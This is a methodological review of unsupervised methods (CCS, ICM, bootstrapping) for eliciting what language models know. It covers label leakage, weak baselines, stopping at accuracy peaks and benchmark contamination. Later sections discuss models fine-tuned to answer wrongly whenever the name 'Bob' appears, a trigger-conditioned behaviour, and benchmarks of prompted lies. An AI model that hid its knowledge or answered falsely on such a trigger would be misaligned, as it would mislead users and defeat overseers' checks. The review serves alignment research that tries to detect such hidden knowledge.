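Random directions can score well partly because the scoring keeps the better of a probe's two possible signs. Suppose that half of all random directions classify 70% of the questions correctly and the other half classify 30% correctly. Their average accuracy is 50%, but every one of them scores 70% once the evaluator has picked the sign. Picking the sign uses the test labels, so 50% is the wrong baseline for any probe scored this way. The activations matter too, because a random direction can only score this well if the activations for true and false texts lie far enough apart for many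 directions to partly separate them.

The fraction of the gap a probe recovers depends heavily on the choice of floor. If a probe reaches 85% accuracy and the ceiling is 95%, it has recovered 78% of the gap with a floor of 50%, but only half with a floor of 75%.

Roger used only two models, UnifiedQA and GPT-J, and only datasets on which a supervised probe reached at least 90% accuracy. In a comment on Roger's post, Burns agreed that random probes are a better baseline than guessing but doubted that they perform as well on most models and datasets. UnifiedQA was trained specifically to answer questions, which could make truth unusually easy to find. Roger concluded that CCS beats random probes, but "not by a huge margin". Burns objected to that description of the margin, since going from 75% to 95% accuracy cuts errors fivefold, from 25% to 5%.

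Training clearly improves CCS's accuracy in Roger's experiments, but by less than a comparison with 50% would suggest. Burns and colleagues did not measure random probes in their experiments, so we don't know how close one would have come to CCS's 71.2% average.

### ICM and other sources of labels

ICM's results look much stronger. Wen and colleagues tested it mainly on three benchmarks. In GSM8K, the model judges whether a solution to a grade-school math problem is correct. In TruthfulQA, it judges answers to questions that invite common misconceptions. In Alpaca, it judges which of two replies to a user is more helpful and harmless. They fine-tuned pretrained Llama 3.1 models on between 2,000 and 2,600 examples, using labels from several sources, and compared the resulting models' accuracy on separate test questions. They used a model with 8 billion parameters (adjustable weights) for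 GSM8K and one with 70 billion for the other two benchmarks.

| Method | GSM8K | TruthfulQA | Alpaca |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot, approximate | 48 | 60 | 50 |
| CCS probe | 67.0 | 63.0 | 53.0 |
| Fine-tuning on GPT-4o's labels | 75.1 | 81.9 | 65.2 |
| Fine-tuning on human labels | – | – | 65.5 |
| Fine-tuning on ICM's labels | 77.0 | 90.9 | 68.0 |
| Fine-tuning on golden labels | 78.1 | 92.0 | – |

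ICM recovers about 96% of the gap on GSM8K and 97% on TruthfulQA, using the approximate zero-shot scores as the baseline. The TruthfulQA result needs separate scrutiny because the consistency rule for that dataset drew on the reference answers. Model size also matters, as ICM fell moderately short of golden labels on TruthfulQA with the 8-billion-parameter model.

Wen and colleagues describe these results as matching golden supervision. Chance could produce the differences of 1.1 points, since an accuracy of 91% on a test set of 1,000 questions has a standard error of roughly 0.9 points. But the results are also compatible with a real advantage of two or three points for golden labels. The error margins of one point or less that Wen and colleagues report don't rule out such an advantage, because they cover variation between training runs but not variation from the choice of test questions.

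For the GPT-4o baseline, Wen and colleagues asked GPT-4o to judge each example ten times and trained Llama on the majority answers. This baseline is demanding because GPT-4o is a commercial model trained extensively on human feedback. ICM beat it on every dataset, but only by 1.9 points on GSM8K and 2.8 on Alpaca. The margin was large only on TruthfulQA, where the consistency rule may have helped.

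On Alpaca, ICM also beat human labels, by 2.5 points. With 933 test items, each accuracy has a standard error of about 1.5 points, so the lead is suggestive at best. The human training labels came from one annotator per example, while the golden test labels were the majority vote of four people. Even if the lead is real, it therefore shows only that ICM's labels were better than a single annotator's for predicting what a small group would say. That's useful to a developer, but it can't show that the model knows anything about helpfulness that people don't, because the test measures agreement with people's opinions.

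ICM beats CCS by 10 to 28 points, but the two methods differ in both their objective and how they use it. ICM supplied labels for fine-tuning a whole model, whereas CCS trained a single linear probe, and fine-tuning may be a more powerful way to use the same information. CCS did get some help, since Wen and colleagues report results for its best layer and better sign, both of which take labels to choose. A fairer test would give both methods the same kind of learner. Shrivastava and colleagues did this on a few datasets by training a probe with an objective modeled on mutual predictability, the main part of ICM's objective. The probe performed about as well as CCS and was often very close to the supervised ceiling.

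### Labels that are wrong at random

Wen and colleagues compared ICM's labels with labels that had the same overall accuracy but randomly placed errors, using each set as examples in long prompts. This tested whether a pretrained model tolerates a fair number of wrong labels, in which case any labels of about the same accuracy could match golden ones. ICM's labels always gave substantially better results.

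Wen and colleagues suspect that ICM's labels fit the model's own understanding of the task better. This is plausible because the search tends to keep an error only if the model can predict it from the other labels. Unlike random errors, ICM's errors therefore follow a rule that the model can apply. The experiment is good evidence that the accuracy of a set of labels does not determine how well a model learns from it. It is weaker evidence that the rule is the right one, since labels that followed some other familiar concept would also be easy to learn.

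A formatting problem may have widened the difference. Shrivastava and colleagues found that the prompts in Wen and colleagues' experiments ended with a stray space. Llama models normally attach a space to the start of the next word, so text that ends in a space leads them to predict a number. Removing the space improved zero-shot accuracy slightly and improved accuracy with random labels more. If the space similarly lowered accuracy with labels that contain random errors, the original comparison was too favorable to ICM.

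### An assistant trained without human preference labels

Wen and colleagues also used ICM to train an assistant close to a commercial product. They built 5,000 pairs of outputs and used the faster variant of ICM, with the pretrained version of Claude 4 Sonnet, to label which output in each pair was more helpful, harmless and honest. They fine-tuned the same model on those labels to make a reward model, which scores responses. They then trained the assistant by reinforcement learning on 250,000 attempts at math, coding and instruction-following tasks, using the reward model's scores as the reward. They trained a second assistant the same way, but its reward model had been trained on production-grade human labels.

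The two assistants got similar scores on average. The one without human labels did better on chat and safety and worse on math and code. It also reached a given level on the chat prompts about 2.5 times as quickly.

A production reward model based on Claude 4 Opus did all the scoring, so the result shows that another of Anthropic's models rated the two assistants' responses about equally. Its scores could be biased toward either assistant. It may have favored the assistant trained with human labels if it learned from similar labels itself. If pretrained Claude models tend to rate answers like one another but differently from people, it may have favored the unsupervised assistant. The unsupervised assistant scored lower on math and code, where an evaluator could most easily check the responses directly. Wen and colleagues suspect that the human labels were better for such clear-cut tasks.

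They also measured the reward models' accuracy against the reference labels of RewardBench, a benchmark for reward models. For Claude 4 Sonnet, ICM with 5,000 unlabeled pairs beat training on 512 human labels by 6%, but did worse on average than training on 5,000. For the weaker Claude 3.5 Haiku, ICM beat training on 512 labels by 15.2% and training on 5,000 by a small margin. On two difficult parts of the benchmark, one about chat and one about math, most of the reward models did little better than chance. The Sonnet model trained on 5,000 human labels reached 66%.

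Human labels made the reward model more accurate on difficult chat comparisons, yet the unsupervised assistant learned faster on difficult chat prompts. Approval by the Opus model and agreement with reference labels may measure different things, which is a reason not to base an accuracy claim on the assistant experiment alone.

### How far random labels and bootstrapping go

ICM's search starts with random labels, enforces consistency, and feeds the model's predictions back into its prompt. Any of these might account for its success. Shrivastava and colleagues tested the simpler ingredients separately on the same datasets. They used zero-shot accuracy as the baseline and accuracy with golden labels as the ceiling, and reported ranges across datasets.

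| Method | Gap recovered by prompting | Gap recovered by fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Random labels | 53–93% | 62–96% |
| Bootstrapping with enforced consistency | 83–100% | 91–99% |

In the fine-tuning version of the first row, random labels appear only in the prompt. The model uses that prompt to label training examples and then learns from its own predictions.

On GSM8K, a prompt with four randomly labeled solutions gave an accuracy of about 61%, roughly 10 points more than a prompt with no examples. Sixteen examples with golden labels gave about 68%. The random labels recovered about 59% of the gap between no examples and golden labels, without any information about which solutions were correct. On Alpaca, one randomly labeled example came within a point of few-shot prompting with golden labels. Shrivastava and colleagues think the examples help because they make the task's concepts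 and format stand out to the model, whatever their labels.

Enforcing consistency also helped a lot. On Alpaca and GSM8K, fine-tuning on zero-shot predictions after repairing the contradictions nearly matched fine-tuning on golden labels, but it did not on TruthfulQA. Bootstrapping improved accuracy on TruthfulQA from the first round, but took at least two rounds to improve it much on GSM8K. Passing only the most confident predictions to the next round made little difference in the end.

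The simple methods are also much faster. With the 70-billion-parameter model and four high-end AI chips, ICM took hours to label 256 examples. Bootstrapping labeled 1,000 examples in about 40 minutes when the prompt was built up to 128 examples, and in a few minutes when the prompt was shorter.

Mutual predictability may still be useful. Bootstrapping may increase it indirectly, and the comparison with ICM was not direct. Shrivastava and colleagues could not reproduce ICM's results, so they used the published scores, which came from the prompts with the stray space. To show that the search is worth running, someone would now have to compare it with bootstrapping using the same prompts and model.

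Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei (2026) applied ICM to moral judgments, a new kind of question for the method. Using three benchmarks and four language models, they found that it outperformed all their pretrained and chatbot baselines. Beating a pretrained model's zero-shot answers doesn't show that ICM's search was needed, however, because prompts with random labels usually did so too on the datasets of Shrivastava and colleagues.

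Theory doesn't establish whether favoring coherent answers is more accurate than the alternatives either. Qiu and colleagues prove that, when some labels are available, favoring answers that are coherent under a good pretrained model maximizes a particular lower bound on worst-case accuracy. They caution that another method could still do better in typical cases, and that they have not compared coherence with its alternatives under equal computation.

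An experiment by Qiu and colleagues also shows how a weak baseline can make a method look better than it is. They had a small model, Llama 3.2 1B Instruct, answer 100 GSM8K problems and then repeatedly revise its answers based on its other answers. With the best of four settings, accuracy rose from 24.9% to 35.6% on average over 100 runs. But Meta, which developed the model, reports 44.4% for it on GSM8K. The prompts and scoring differ, as Qiu and colleagues note, but much of the gain could be recovery from a poor starting point. They also report an average peak of 45.9%, but finding the peak requires checking every round against the correct answers, so a user without labels could expect only about the final 35.6%.

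The baseline also matters for ICM. On another dataset, where the model predicts an author's gender, Shrivastava and colleagues measured zero-shot accuracy at about 75% instead of the reported 65%, and accuracy with golden labels at 78% instead of 80%. The gap between the two was therefore about 3 points instead of 15, possibly in part because of the prompt format.

### When the ceiling is too low

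Wen and colleagues trained on 2,000 to 2,600 examples, but GSM8K and Alpaca contain more than ten times as many with golden labels. When Shrivastava and colleagues used about 30,000, fine-tuning on golden labels improved by about 10 points. The cheap methods improved by less, and in most cases not at all. Some collapsed to 50–55% accuracy within one or two passes through the data. Generating the labels once, instead of renewing them during training, prevented the collapse, but the methods still did not benefit from the extra data. Shrivastava and colleagues did not test ICM at this scale.

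On GSM8K, ICM's 77.0% accuracy recovers 96% of the gap between 48% and the supervised ceiling of 78.1%. If training on more golden labels raised that ceiling by 10 points and ICM's accuracy stayed the same, ICM would recover only about 72% of the gap.

The right ceiling depends on the claim being tested. Shrivastava and colleagues think that the larger training runs probably teach the model something new. If so, the smaller ceiling is closer to what the model already knew, and a method that only elicits knowledge shouldn't have to exceed it. But more labels might also draw out existing knowledge more thoroughly, and we can't tell from the accuracy scores which is happening. The distinction hardly matters to a developer choosing between methods, because golden fine-tuning is better if 30,000 good labels are available. An evaluator can avoid picking one ceiling by reporting the gap recovered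 at several sizes of labeled dataset.

Matching supervised training is weak evidence that unsupervised elicitation works if random labels do nearly as well, or if supervised accuracy rises with more data. Both happened on these benchmarks. Shrivastava and colleagues conclude that closing most of the gap to a model trained on fewer than 3,000 golden labels is "not a very high bar" on datasets like Alpaca and GSM8K. Their test conditions were also favorable, because the training data was roughly balanced and every question had a definite answer.

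### When a method has to beat supervised training

Where good labels are plentiful, an unsupervised method can still be useful if it is nearly as accurate as supervised training and costs less. The user can check a sample of its answers to confirm that the accuracy is close.

But in the case that motivates this research, the available labels contain mistakes and nobody has golden labels, so the method has to beat training on the flawed ones. Suppose that training on flawed labels gives 70% accuracy, an unsupervised method gives 75%, and training on golden labels would give 85%. The unsupervised method is the best available choice, even though it is well below 85%. If training on the flawed labels gave 80% instead, the unsupervised method would be the wrong choice, however much it improved on its zero-shot baseline.

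The flawed labels in the test should be the best that people could realistically supply. A single annotator, as on Alpaca, is a weak baseline. For an important question, developers could pay experts, give them more time, combine several opinions or let them use AI tools. They could also train on easier questions that people answer reliably. A method that beats one hurried annotator may do worse than any of these, as happened when the comparison for Claude 4 Sonnet used 5,000 production-grade labels.

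It is not sensible to require an unsupervised method to beat training on golden labels when the benchmark's reference answers come from the same source as those labels. Where the reference answers are wrong, the method loses points for being right, and a supervised model that has learned the same mistakes gains points. A benchmark can reward a method for being right where annotators were wrong only if its reference answers come from a better source than the annotators' labels.

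## Finding labels that leak into an unsupervised evaluation

Comparing an unsupervised method with supervised training makes sense only if the unsupervised method did not use the correct answers, or labels. Researchers need the labels to score the method, so the labels are usually in the same files as the questions, and they can affect a result even if nobody trains on them. A researcher might use them to decide which side of a probe means "true", which layer to read, which questions to include or when to stop a search. For each decision, an evaluator can ask whether someone without the labels could have made it.

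Researchers can check for many leaks at once by replacing every golden label with a random one, rerunning the whole pipeline from the raw data with the same random seeds, and comparing the new predictions with the original ones. If the method uses no labels, the predictions should not change. The test can't detect answers that the model saw in pretraining, or settings that researchers chose in earlier experiments that used labels.

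### Which side of a probe means "true"

The CCS loss doesn't determine a probe's sign. Burns and colleagues score each test set with both signs and keep the higher accuracy, and Canavan and colleagues keep the sign with the higher AUROC.

Even a probe that guesses gains from this. On n independent items, a guesser's accuracy varies around 50% with a standard deviation of 50/√n percentage points. Keeping the better sign turns every shortfall into a surplus, so the expected score is 50% plus the average distance from 50%, which is about 0.8 standard deviations:

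expected accuracy ≈ 50% + 40%/√n

That gives 52% on 400 items, the size of most of Burns and colleagues' test sets, and 54% on 100 items. The score rises further if a researcher tries several layers or random seeds and reports the best result.

| Independent test items | Better sign | Better sign, best of 10 probes | Better sign, best of 30 probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 54.0% | 59.4% | 61.6% |
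| 400 | 52.0% | 54.7% | 55.8% |
| 1,000 | 51.3% | 53.0% | 53.7% |

The last two columns assume that the probes guess independently. Neighboring layers tend to give similar probes, so choosing among them inflates the score less than the columns show. Related test items inflate it more. If a probe tends to get all the candidate solutions to a math problem right or wrong together, 1,000 solutions behave like a much smaller test set.

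These amounts matter most for scores near 50%. Wen and colleagues report 53.0% for CCS on Alpaca, using its best layer and better sign on 933 test items. A probe that guesses at random would be expected to score 51.3% if only the better sign is chosen, and 53.1% if the best of ten independent layers is chosen as well, so the reported score is little evidence that CCS found anything. CCS was the baseline, so choosing its layer and sign this way only made ICM's lead look smaller.

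Noise can't explain CCS's average accuracy of about 71% in the original experiments. A probe with a true accuracy of 70% would almost never score below 50% on 400 items, so keeping the better sign would add practically nothing to its score. But a user with no labels would have two opposite sets of answers, one 70% accurate and the other 30%, and wouldn't know which was which. Choosing the sign separately for each test set also hides a possible failure, because a probe whose high outputs meant "true" on one dataset and "false" on another would score well on both.

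Burns and colleagues suggest a way to find out which side of the probe means "true" without using labels. They would join a statement from one side to a statement from the other, using "and", which should give a false statement, or "or", which should give a true one. They say this works in principle if the model can handle such compounds, but they report no test of it. A test would need many pairs, because the probe makes mistakes, and would have to check that compound sentences don't all land on one side simply because they are longer.

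An easier solution is to use a few labels openly. If a probe is 70% accurate on obvious statements and its errors are independent, a majority vote over 21 such statements picks the right sign about 97% of the time. The method is no longer strictly unsupervised, but anyone could supply the labels it needs.

### Layers, prompts and other settings

Burns and colleagues made most of their other choices without labels. They read the last layer by default, and for models with both an encoder and a decoder, they used whichever generally gave the lower CCS loss. The exception is an experiment on how much data CCS needs, where they trained on the prompt with the highest zero-shot accuracy. Finding that prompt takes labels, so their result that CCS often works with very few contrast pairs assumes someone has already picked a good prompt.

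Canavan and colleagues did not let any method use information in training about the balance of true and false labels, the distracting features in the data, or which questions have objective answers. But they read activations from the layer where CCS did best on the unmodified GSM8K dataset, and they needed labels to identify that layer. This probably helped CCS. However, their main finding is that the methods do badly on harder datasets, and failure despite such help is stronger evidence of a weakness.

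The influence of labels on default settings is harder to trace. Wen and colleagues set ICM's weight α without validation data, but they must have scored some results against labels to learn that starting the search with eight random labels works better than starting with none. Such tuning is a normal part of developing a method, and it does no harm if the researchers then fix the settings and try new datasets. But if the best settings vary by task, a user with an unlabeled task has no way to find them.

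### Datasets that labels have shaped

Building a test set with 500 true and 500 false items requires knowing which items are true. Burns and colleagues balanced their datasets this way, and Canavan and colleagues kept one correct and one incorrect solution for each GSM8K question. The balance helps any method that assumes it, and some methods do much worse without it.

Some datasets are balanced without using labels. Each pair of replies in Alpaca gives two claims, that A is better than B and that B is better than A, so half the claims are true whichever reply is better. The author-gender dataset has the same form, but each pair contains one blog post by a man and one by a woman, so building the pairs required knowing the authors' genders. If posts were paired at random, many pairs would have two authors of the same gender and no correct answer. ICM's high accuracy on this dataset therefore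 doesn't show that it could sort a random collection of posts by author gender.

### The leak in TruthfulQA

ICM needs a rule for which labels contradict one another. Wen and colleagues state the rule for GSM8K and TruthfulQA as "two different answers cannot both be true". That rule would often be wrong on TruthfulQA, because many of its questions have several correct answers in different words. According to Shrivastava and colleagues, Wen and colleagues' experiments actually used the golden labels to define consistency. Two answers to the same question had to get the same label if their golden labels matched, and opposite labels if they differed. Shrivastava and colleagues kept this scheme in their own experiments for comparison, but warn that it can leak information about the golden labels.

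ICM isn't given which group of answers is true, but it is given how the answers are grouped, and that alone helps a lot. Suppose a question has three true and three false answers, and the model judges each one correctly with a probability of 70%, independently of the others. Without the groups, its labels are 70% accurate. With the groups, only two labelings are possible, and choosing the one that agrees with most of the six judgments (with a coin flip for ties) gets all six labels right 84% of the time. If the model is certain about even one answer, the grouping determines the other five labels.

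Sometimes the groups alone reveal the correct labels. Shrivastava and colleagues cite the question "What is the biggest city in Europe that doesn't host the national government?" The dataset includes the answers London, Rome, Moscow and Saint Petersburg, all with the same golden label. At most one can be correct, so if all four must share a label, it has to be "False". The model can infer this without any knowledge of European capitals. ICM's score could also favor the right labeling, because a prompt that marks four contradictory claims "True" makes each label harder to predict.

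This leak alone could produce something close to ICM's main result on TruthfulQA, because a model trained on ICM's labels will perform more like one trained on golden labels as the leak brings the two sets of labels closer together. The leak probably doesn't account for the whole gain, since Wen and colleagues found only moderately worse results on TruthfulQA when they removed the consistency rule. But even a moderate loss would leave ICM short of golden labels, so the near-match is not evidence of what ICM can do unsupervised. A cleaner experiment could use another model to identify which answers contradict each other and build the groups from its output.

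Wen and colleagues looked for leaks because their results seemed too good to be true. They reran the experiment several times on different datasets, copied the data into a new file without the labels and ran ICM on that file, and had one coauthor replicate the findings on another model with separate code. These are good checks against accidentally training on the labels, but they would not detect the TruthfulQA leak if the new file kept the markers showing which answers belong together.

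The rules for the other two main datasets need no labels. On Alpaca, the program only has to recognize the same two replies in reverse order, and on GSM8K it compares final numbers. Shrivastava and colleagues' version of the GSM8K rule also gives solutions with the same final number the same label. This can assign the wrong label, because the golden labels also depend on the intermediate steps, but it doesn't leak the golden labels.

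### Stopping at the peak

Some unsupervised methods improve for a while and then get worse. Zhang, Cheng and Chu (2026), in *When and Why Does Unsupervised RL Succeed in Mathematical Reasoning?*, trained models on math problems by reinforcement learning, with rewards based only on how confident or how short the model's solutions were. Accuracy on the validation problems eventually collapsed with every reward, so they stopped each run at its peak and tested that version. With a reward for short solutions, Qwen3-8B averaged 63.1% on six benchmarks, compared with 41.0% before training and 62.6% after training on correct answers. Finding the peak required labels, so a user without them could not count on reaching 63.1%.

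The method's own reward doesn't show when to stop training either. In *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) rewarded a model for agreeing with the majority of its own answers, and the reward kept rising after accuracy had begun to fall. They tuned the settings for five rewards of this general type, and nearly all settings eventually led to a decline. Even the most stable ones collapsed after about 1,000 training steps. Training on 128 problems or fewer avoided the collapse for the 600 steps they tried, while training on 512 or more did not. A user without labels could therefore keep the training set small, although the evidence for doing so comes from labeled experiments on one small model.

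A measure described as label-free can still depend on labels. He et al. suggest using how long a model takes to collapse to predict how much it would gain from ordinary reinforcement learning. They say this requires no ground-truth labels, but they define the collapse as the step at which "reward accuracy" falls below 1%, and reward accuracy measures agreement with the ground-truth reward.

ICM's accuracy also depends on when the search stops. Shrivastava and colleagues ran Wen and colleagues' published code on two datasets. On Alpaca, label accuracy rose to about 75% and then fell to about 46%, no better than guessing, before the search had finished a batch of 256 examples. On the gender dataset, it reached about 65% and then fell to about 60%. Wen and colleagues confirmed that these runs used the same settings as their published results. Other researchers told Shrivastava and colleagues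 about similar problems.

Shrivastava and colleagues reject stopping the Alpaca search early and reporting 75%, because a user of an unsupervised method can't be assumed to have labels good enough to find the peak, and the period of high accuracy was short. ICM's own score may not help much, since the search is designed to raise it whether or not the labels are becoming more accurate. To stop early fairly, the researchers would need a rule that uses no external labels, such as halting when the average log-probability per label starts to drop. They would have to choose the rule in advance and test it on other datasets. Experiments by He and colleagues give reason to doubt that an internal signal like this would work.

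The failed runs cover two datasets and don't show that the published scores are wrong. The coauthor's replication suggests that the findings don't depend on a single program, and Alizadeh and colleagues, an outside team, also used ICM successfully on moral judgments. But neither result explains the collapse on Alpaca. Until an outside team reproduces the Alpaca and gender scores with a label-free stopping rule, those scores deserve less weight than the size of ICM's lead suggests.

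### Benchmark answers in the pretraining data

A model's pretraining data may have included a benchmark's questions and answers. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested for this by giving models the first 60% of each problem in MATH-500, a widely used math benchmark, and letting them continue. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest of the problem word for word in 54.6% of cases and gave the correct answer in 53.6%, even though the cut had often removed the question itself. On a benchmark released after the model, these figures fell to 0% and 2%. Llama 3.1 8B scored only 3.8% and 2.4% on MATH-500.

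This contamination can make a useless training signal look effective. Random rewards raised Qwen's accuracy on MATH-500 but left Llama's nearly unchanged or lowered it. On newly generated arithmetic problems, which Qwen could not have memorized, only correct rewards raised its accuracy steadily.

Wen and colleagues can't inspect Llama's training data, but they give four reasons to worry less about contamination in their results. One is that Llama's zero-shot accuracy was close to chance. This is weak evidence, because a poor prompt can also lower accuracy, and an elicitation method might recover memorized answers that plain questions don't. Another is that they turned GSM8K and TruthfulQA into true-or-false tasks, but a model that has memorized the final answer to a math problem can still use it to judge a proposed solution.

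Their third reason is the difference between Qwen and Llama, which Wu and colleagues' figures support. But Wu and colleagues did not test GSM8K or TruthfulQA, and the only Llama model they used had 8 billion parameters. The TruthfulQA and Alpaca results come from the 70-billion-parameter model, and larger models tend to memorize more. The last reason, that the data for the Claude assistant was not in Claude's pretraining data, is strong but applies only to that experiment. Contamination remains possible on the public benchmarks, though there is little direct evidence for it.

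A method can draw memorized answers out of a model without using labels, and this still counts as elicitation because the model knows those answers. But success on a contaminated test is weak evidence that the method works on questions whose answers nobody has written down. The best protection is a test that is newer than the model. Zhang and colleagues included a 2026 math competition for this reason. Qwen3-8B improved on it from 9.2% to 36.7%, and memorized answers can't explain that gain, though the choice of stopping point could still have inflated it.

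### A checklist

An evaluation can safely use labels if they serve only to measure a result, or to raise a baseline or ceiling that the method has to match. But if the method's score depends on a choice that a user without labels could not make, the evaluation does not show that the method works without supervision.

| Where to look | Harmless | Voids the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Probe sign | Reporting the better sign, with a note, for a probe far above chance; fixing one sign with a few easy statements | Treating a near-chance score as success after choosing the sign; claiming that the probe gives usable answers with no labels at all |
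| Layer, prompt, seed and other settings | Fixing them in advance, choosing by unsupervised loss, or tuning on other datasets | Reporting whichever did best on the test labels |
| Balance of the dataset | Balance that follows from the form of the task, as with swapped comparisons | Selecting items by their labels, then claiming that the method works on unsorted data |
| Consistency rules | Rules that a program can apply to the questions and answers alone | Groups built from golden labels |
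| Stopping point | A fixed number of steps or a label-free rule, chosen beforehand | Stopping at the peak of labeled accuracy |
| Pretraining data | Questions newer than the model, or a disclosed risk of contamination on a benchmark | Using memorized answers as evidence about questions that nobody has answered |

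## Testing on questions the model answers wrongly

Even with no leaked labels, a method can score well on a benchmark by reproducing the model's own answers. When the model answers correctly, its output matches its knowledge, so a probe that copies the output scores as well as one that reads knowledge. Only questions the model answers wrongly can distinguish the two. On those questions, a probe that copies the output is always wrong, while a probe that reads knowledge is still right whenever the model knows the answer. This is the most direct test of whether a method recovers more than the model's output. The knowledge and concealment claims depend on it, but the accuracy claim does not.

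The test requires questions that the model answers wrongly, and separate evidence that it knows the right answers. Without that evidence, a low score may only mean that the model didn't know the answers.

Researchers often report overall accuracy rather than accuracy on the wrong outputs, but the overall figures still set a minimum. If the output is right on a share a of the questions and the method is right on a larger share m, then the method must be right on at least

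(m − a) / (1 − a)

of the questions where the output is wrong. With a = 70% and m = 85%, that is half of them. The true figure could be anything from half to all.

Suppose a CCS probe always gives the same answer as the model. Its accuracy on the questions the model answers wrongly is 0%, but an evaluator who picks whichever sign of the probe scores better on those questions would report 100%. The evaluator should therefore fix the sign using questions the model answers correctly, and report accuracy on both groups.

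Passing this test can show that a method does not copy the model's output, but not whether it detects what the model knows or what people believe. If people know the answers to the test questions, a probe that detects what people believe will pass too.

### Evidence that the model knows the answer

The most common evidence that a model knows the answer to a question it answers wrongly is its behavior in another setting. Cooney and colleagues built a benchmark of prompted lies from trivia questions and kept only the questions that the model answered correctly under a neutral prompt. A guess is unlikely to be right on open-ended trivia, but it is right half the time on a yes-no question, so an evaluator should look for the same correct answer under several wordings. Actions can also reveal a belief, as when a model's translation depends on a fact that it denies knowing.

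Cooney and colleagues list two other sources of evidence. One is the model's internals, though it is hard to get evidence from them that is reliable enough to confirm what another internal method should find. The other is how the model acquired the knowledge, for example through a system prompt or through pretraining on widely known facts. They do not consider any of these sufficient alone. They also warn that the check itself can change the belief. Starting the model's reply with part of the answer may do this, though starting it with "The answer is" probably does not.

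Such evidence usually assumes that a model still knows in one context what it knows in another. Smith and colleagues describe a case where this assumption probably fails. They told Gemini, Google's model, that it was Qwen, a model from another company, and found it very difficult to make Gemini drop the identity. They think the prompt changed what Gemini believed about itself. In the more far-fetched scenarios of MASK, a benchmark of model honesty, asking Gemini to stop role-playing almost always made it identify itself correctly again. An evaluator who labeled "I am Qwen" a lie could mark a probe wrong even though it had read the model's belief correctly.

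### The misleading prefix

Burns and colleagues started each prompt with seven questions that had absurd answers, such as that the 1992 Olympics took place on the moon or that Abraham Lincoln was president in 1955. They hoped the model would continue the pattern and answer the next question wrongly, with its knowledge intact.

| Model | Calibrated zero-shot | Zero-shot with prefix | CCS | CCS with prefix |
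|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 64.3 | 65.6 | 62.1 | 62.2 |
| DeBERTa | 76.3 | 75.5 | 78.5 | 75.4 |
| GPT-J | 56.0 | 59.2 | 61.7 | 61.2 |
| T5 | 58.8 | 56.0 | 71.5 | 73.2 |
| UnifiedQA | 80.4 | 70.9 | 82.1 | 83.8 |
| T0 | 90.5 | 88.2 | 77.6 | 75.0 |

The prefix cut UnifiedQA's zero-shot accuracy by 9.5 points, while CCS's accuracy rose by 1.7 points. By the formula above, CCS must have been right on at least 44% of the questions that UnifiedQA answered wrongly with the prefix. Without the prefix, the lower bound is only 9%. UnifiedQA's higher accuracy without the prefix and a supervised probe's 90.1% accuracy with it suggest that the model still had the knowledge when the prefix was added.

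The prefix had little effect on the other five models, and two of them answered slightly better with it. The experiment therefore tests CCS's robustness to misleading prompts on one model and provides very little evidence about the rest. On DeBERTa and T0, CCS lost more accuracy than the model's output did.

It is also doubtful that the prefix lowered UnifiedQA's accuracy by encouraging false answers. Burns and colleagues found that a prefix of correct answers had a similar effect, and they suggest that the prefix may lower accuracy simply because it makes the prompt unusual. They also looked at the words to which UnifiedQA gave the highest probability when classifying movie reviews. Without the prefix, the top two were "positive" and "negative". With it, most of the top words were unrelated to the review, and many were numbers, like some of the answers in the prefix. They take this as some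 evidence that the model was imitating false text. The prefix seems more likely to have distracted the model from the task, in which case the zero-shot score compares two words that the model has become unlikely to produce. CCS is partly protected against such distraction because the same prefix precedes every question, so subtracting the mean removes any shift that the prefix adds equally to all the activations.

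The result also depends on which part of the model CCS is applied to. UnifiedQA has an encoder, which processes the input, and a decoder, which writes the answer. The figures in the table come from the encoder, which Burns and colleagues chose without using labels. In the decoder, CCS fell from 81.0% to 73.5% with the prefix, nearly as large a drop as the output's. This shows that CCS can follow the model's output when applied to layers near it, so a method that passes the test at one layer may fail at another.

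In a second experiment, Burns and colleagues made the output uninformative instead of wrong. They took a version of DeBERTa trained only to fill in missing words, gave it product reviews with no words missing, and put the candidate label in the middle of the text. CCS reached 93.7%, against 71.6% for a zero-shot score adapted to this setup. CCS evidently doesn't need a useful output. However, the model never gave a false answer, because it had no missing word to fill in.

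Seven silly answers are mild pressure, and CCS has done worse under stronger pressure. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) reports that 70 of 100 CCS runs classified generic questions with at least 90% accuracy in an otherwise empty prompt. The directions from those runs were also often better than chance on questions about consciousness. Within a longer conversation, they were often at or below chance on the same questions, and questions about chakras gave a similar pattern. A score below chance means the direction ranked false answers above true ones. The conversation may have changed what the model believed, with CCS following the change correctly, or CCS may have found whichever answer fits the conversation. Telling these apart would require independent evidence of what the model believed at that point.

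### Models that err for Bob

Researchers can get wrong outputs more reliably by training models to produce them. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned models to answer correctly when the prompt contains the name Alice and to make a systematic error when it contains the name Bob. They made 96 such models, one for each combination of eight base models and 12 datasets. The errors follow simple rules, such as placing a city in the Northern Hemisphere if it lies east of Greenwich, accepting a sum if its first digit is one too high, or calling a review positive if it contains any of 2,000 positive words.

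These models come closer to meeting both conditions. The output usually follows Bob's rule, and the same model gives better answers for Alice. The correct answers also remain readable from the activations in Bob's prompts, where a supervised probe trained on the correct labels reached an AUROC of 0.862, compared with 0.867 in Alice's prompts. This doesn't show that the model uses the information.

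Mallen and colleagues compared seven kinds of linear probe. CCS and the top principal component use labels only to fix the sign. The other five are supervised. Three of these are logistic regression and linear discriminant analysis, which are standard classifiers, and the difference in means, which is the direction from the average false text to the average true one. The other two are logistic regression and the difference in means run on contrast pairs, so they use the same activations as CCS.

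In the main test, the probes were trained on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and tested on the hardest quarter of Bob's. Difficulty depended on things like the size of the numbers in a sum. This imitates cases where people can check easy answers and the model becomes untruthful on hard ones. The floor is the average AUROC against the truth of a probe trained to predict Bob's answers, 0.53, and the ceiling is that of a probe trained on correct labels in Alice's prompts, 0.87.

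| Probe | Gap recovered, Alice to Bob | Gap recovered, Alice's easy to Bob's hard | Gap recovered, everything to Bob's hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression on contrast pairs | 89% | 75% | – |
| Difference in means on contrast pairs | 85% | 72% | – |
| Logistic regression | 81% | 68% | – |
| Difference in means | 76% | 69% | – |
| Linear discriminant analysis | 73% | 60% | – |
| CCS | 66% | 54% | 15% |
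| Top principal component | 66% | 54% | 36% |

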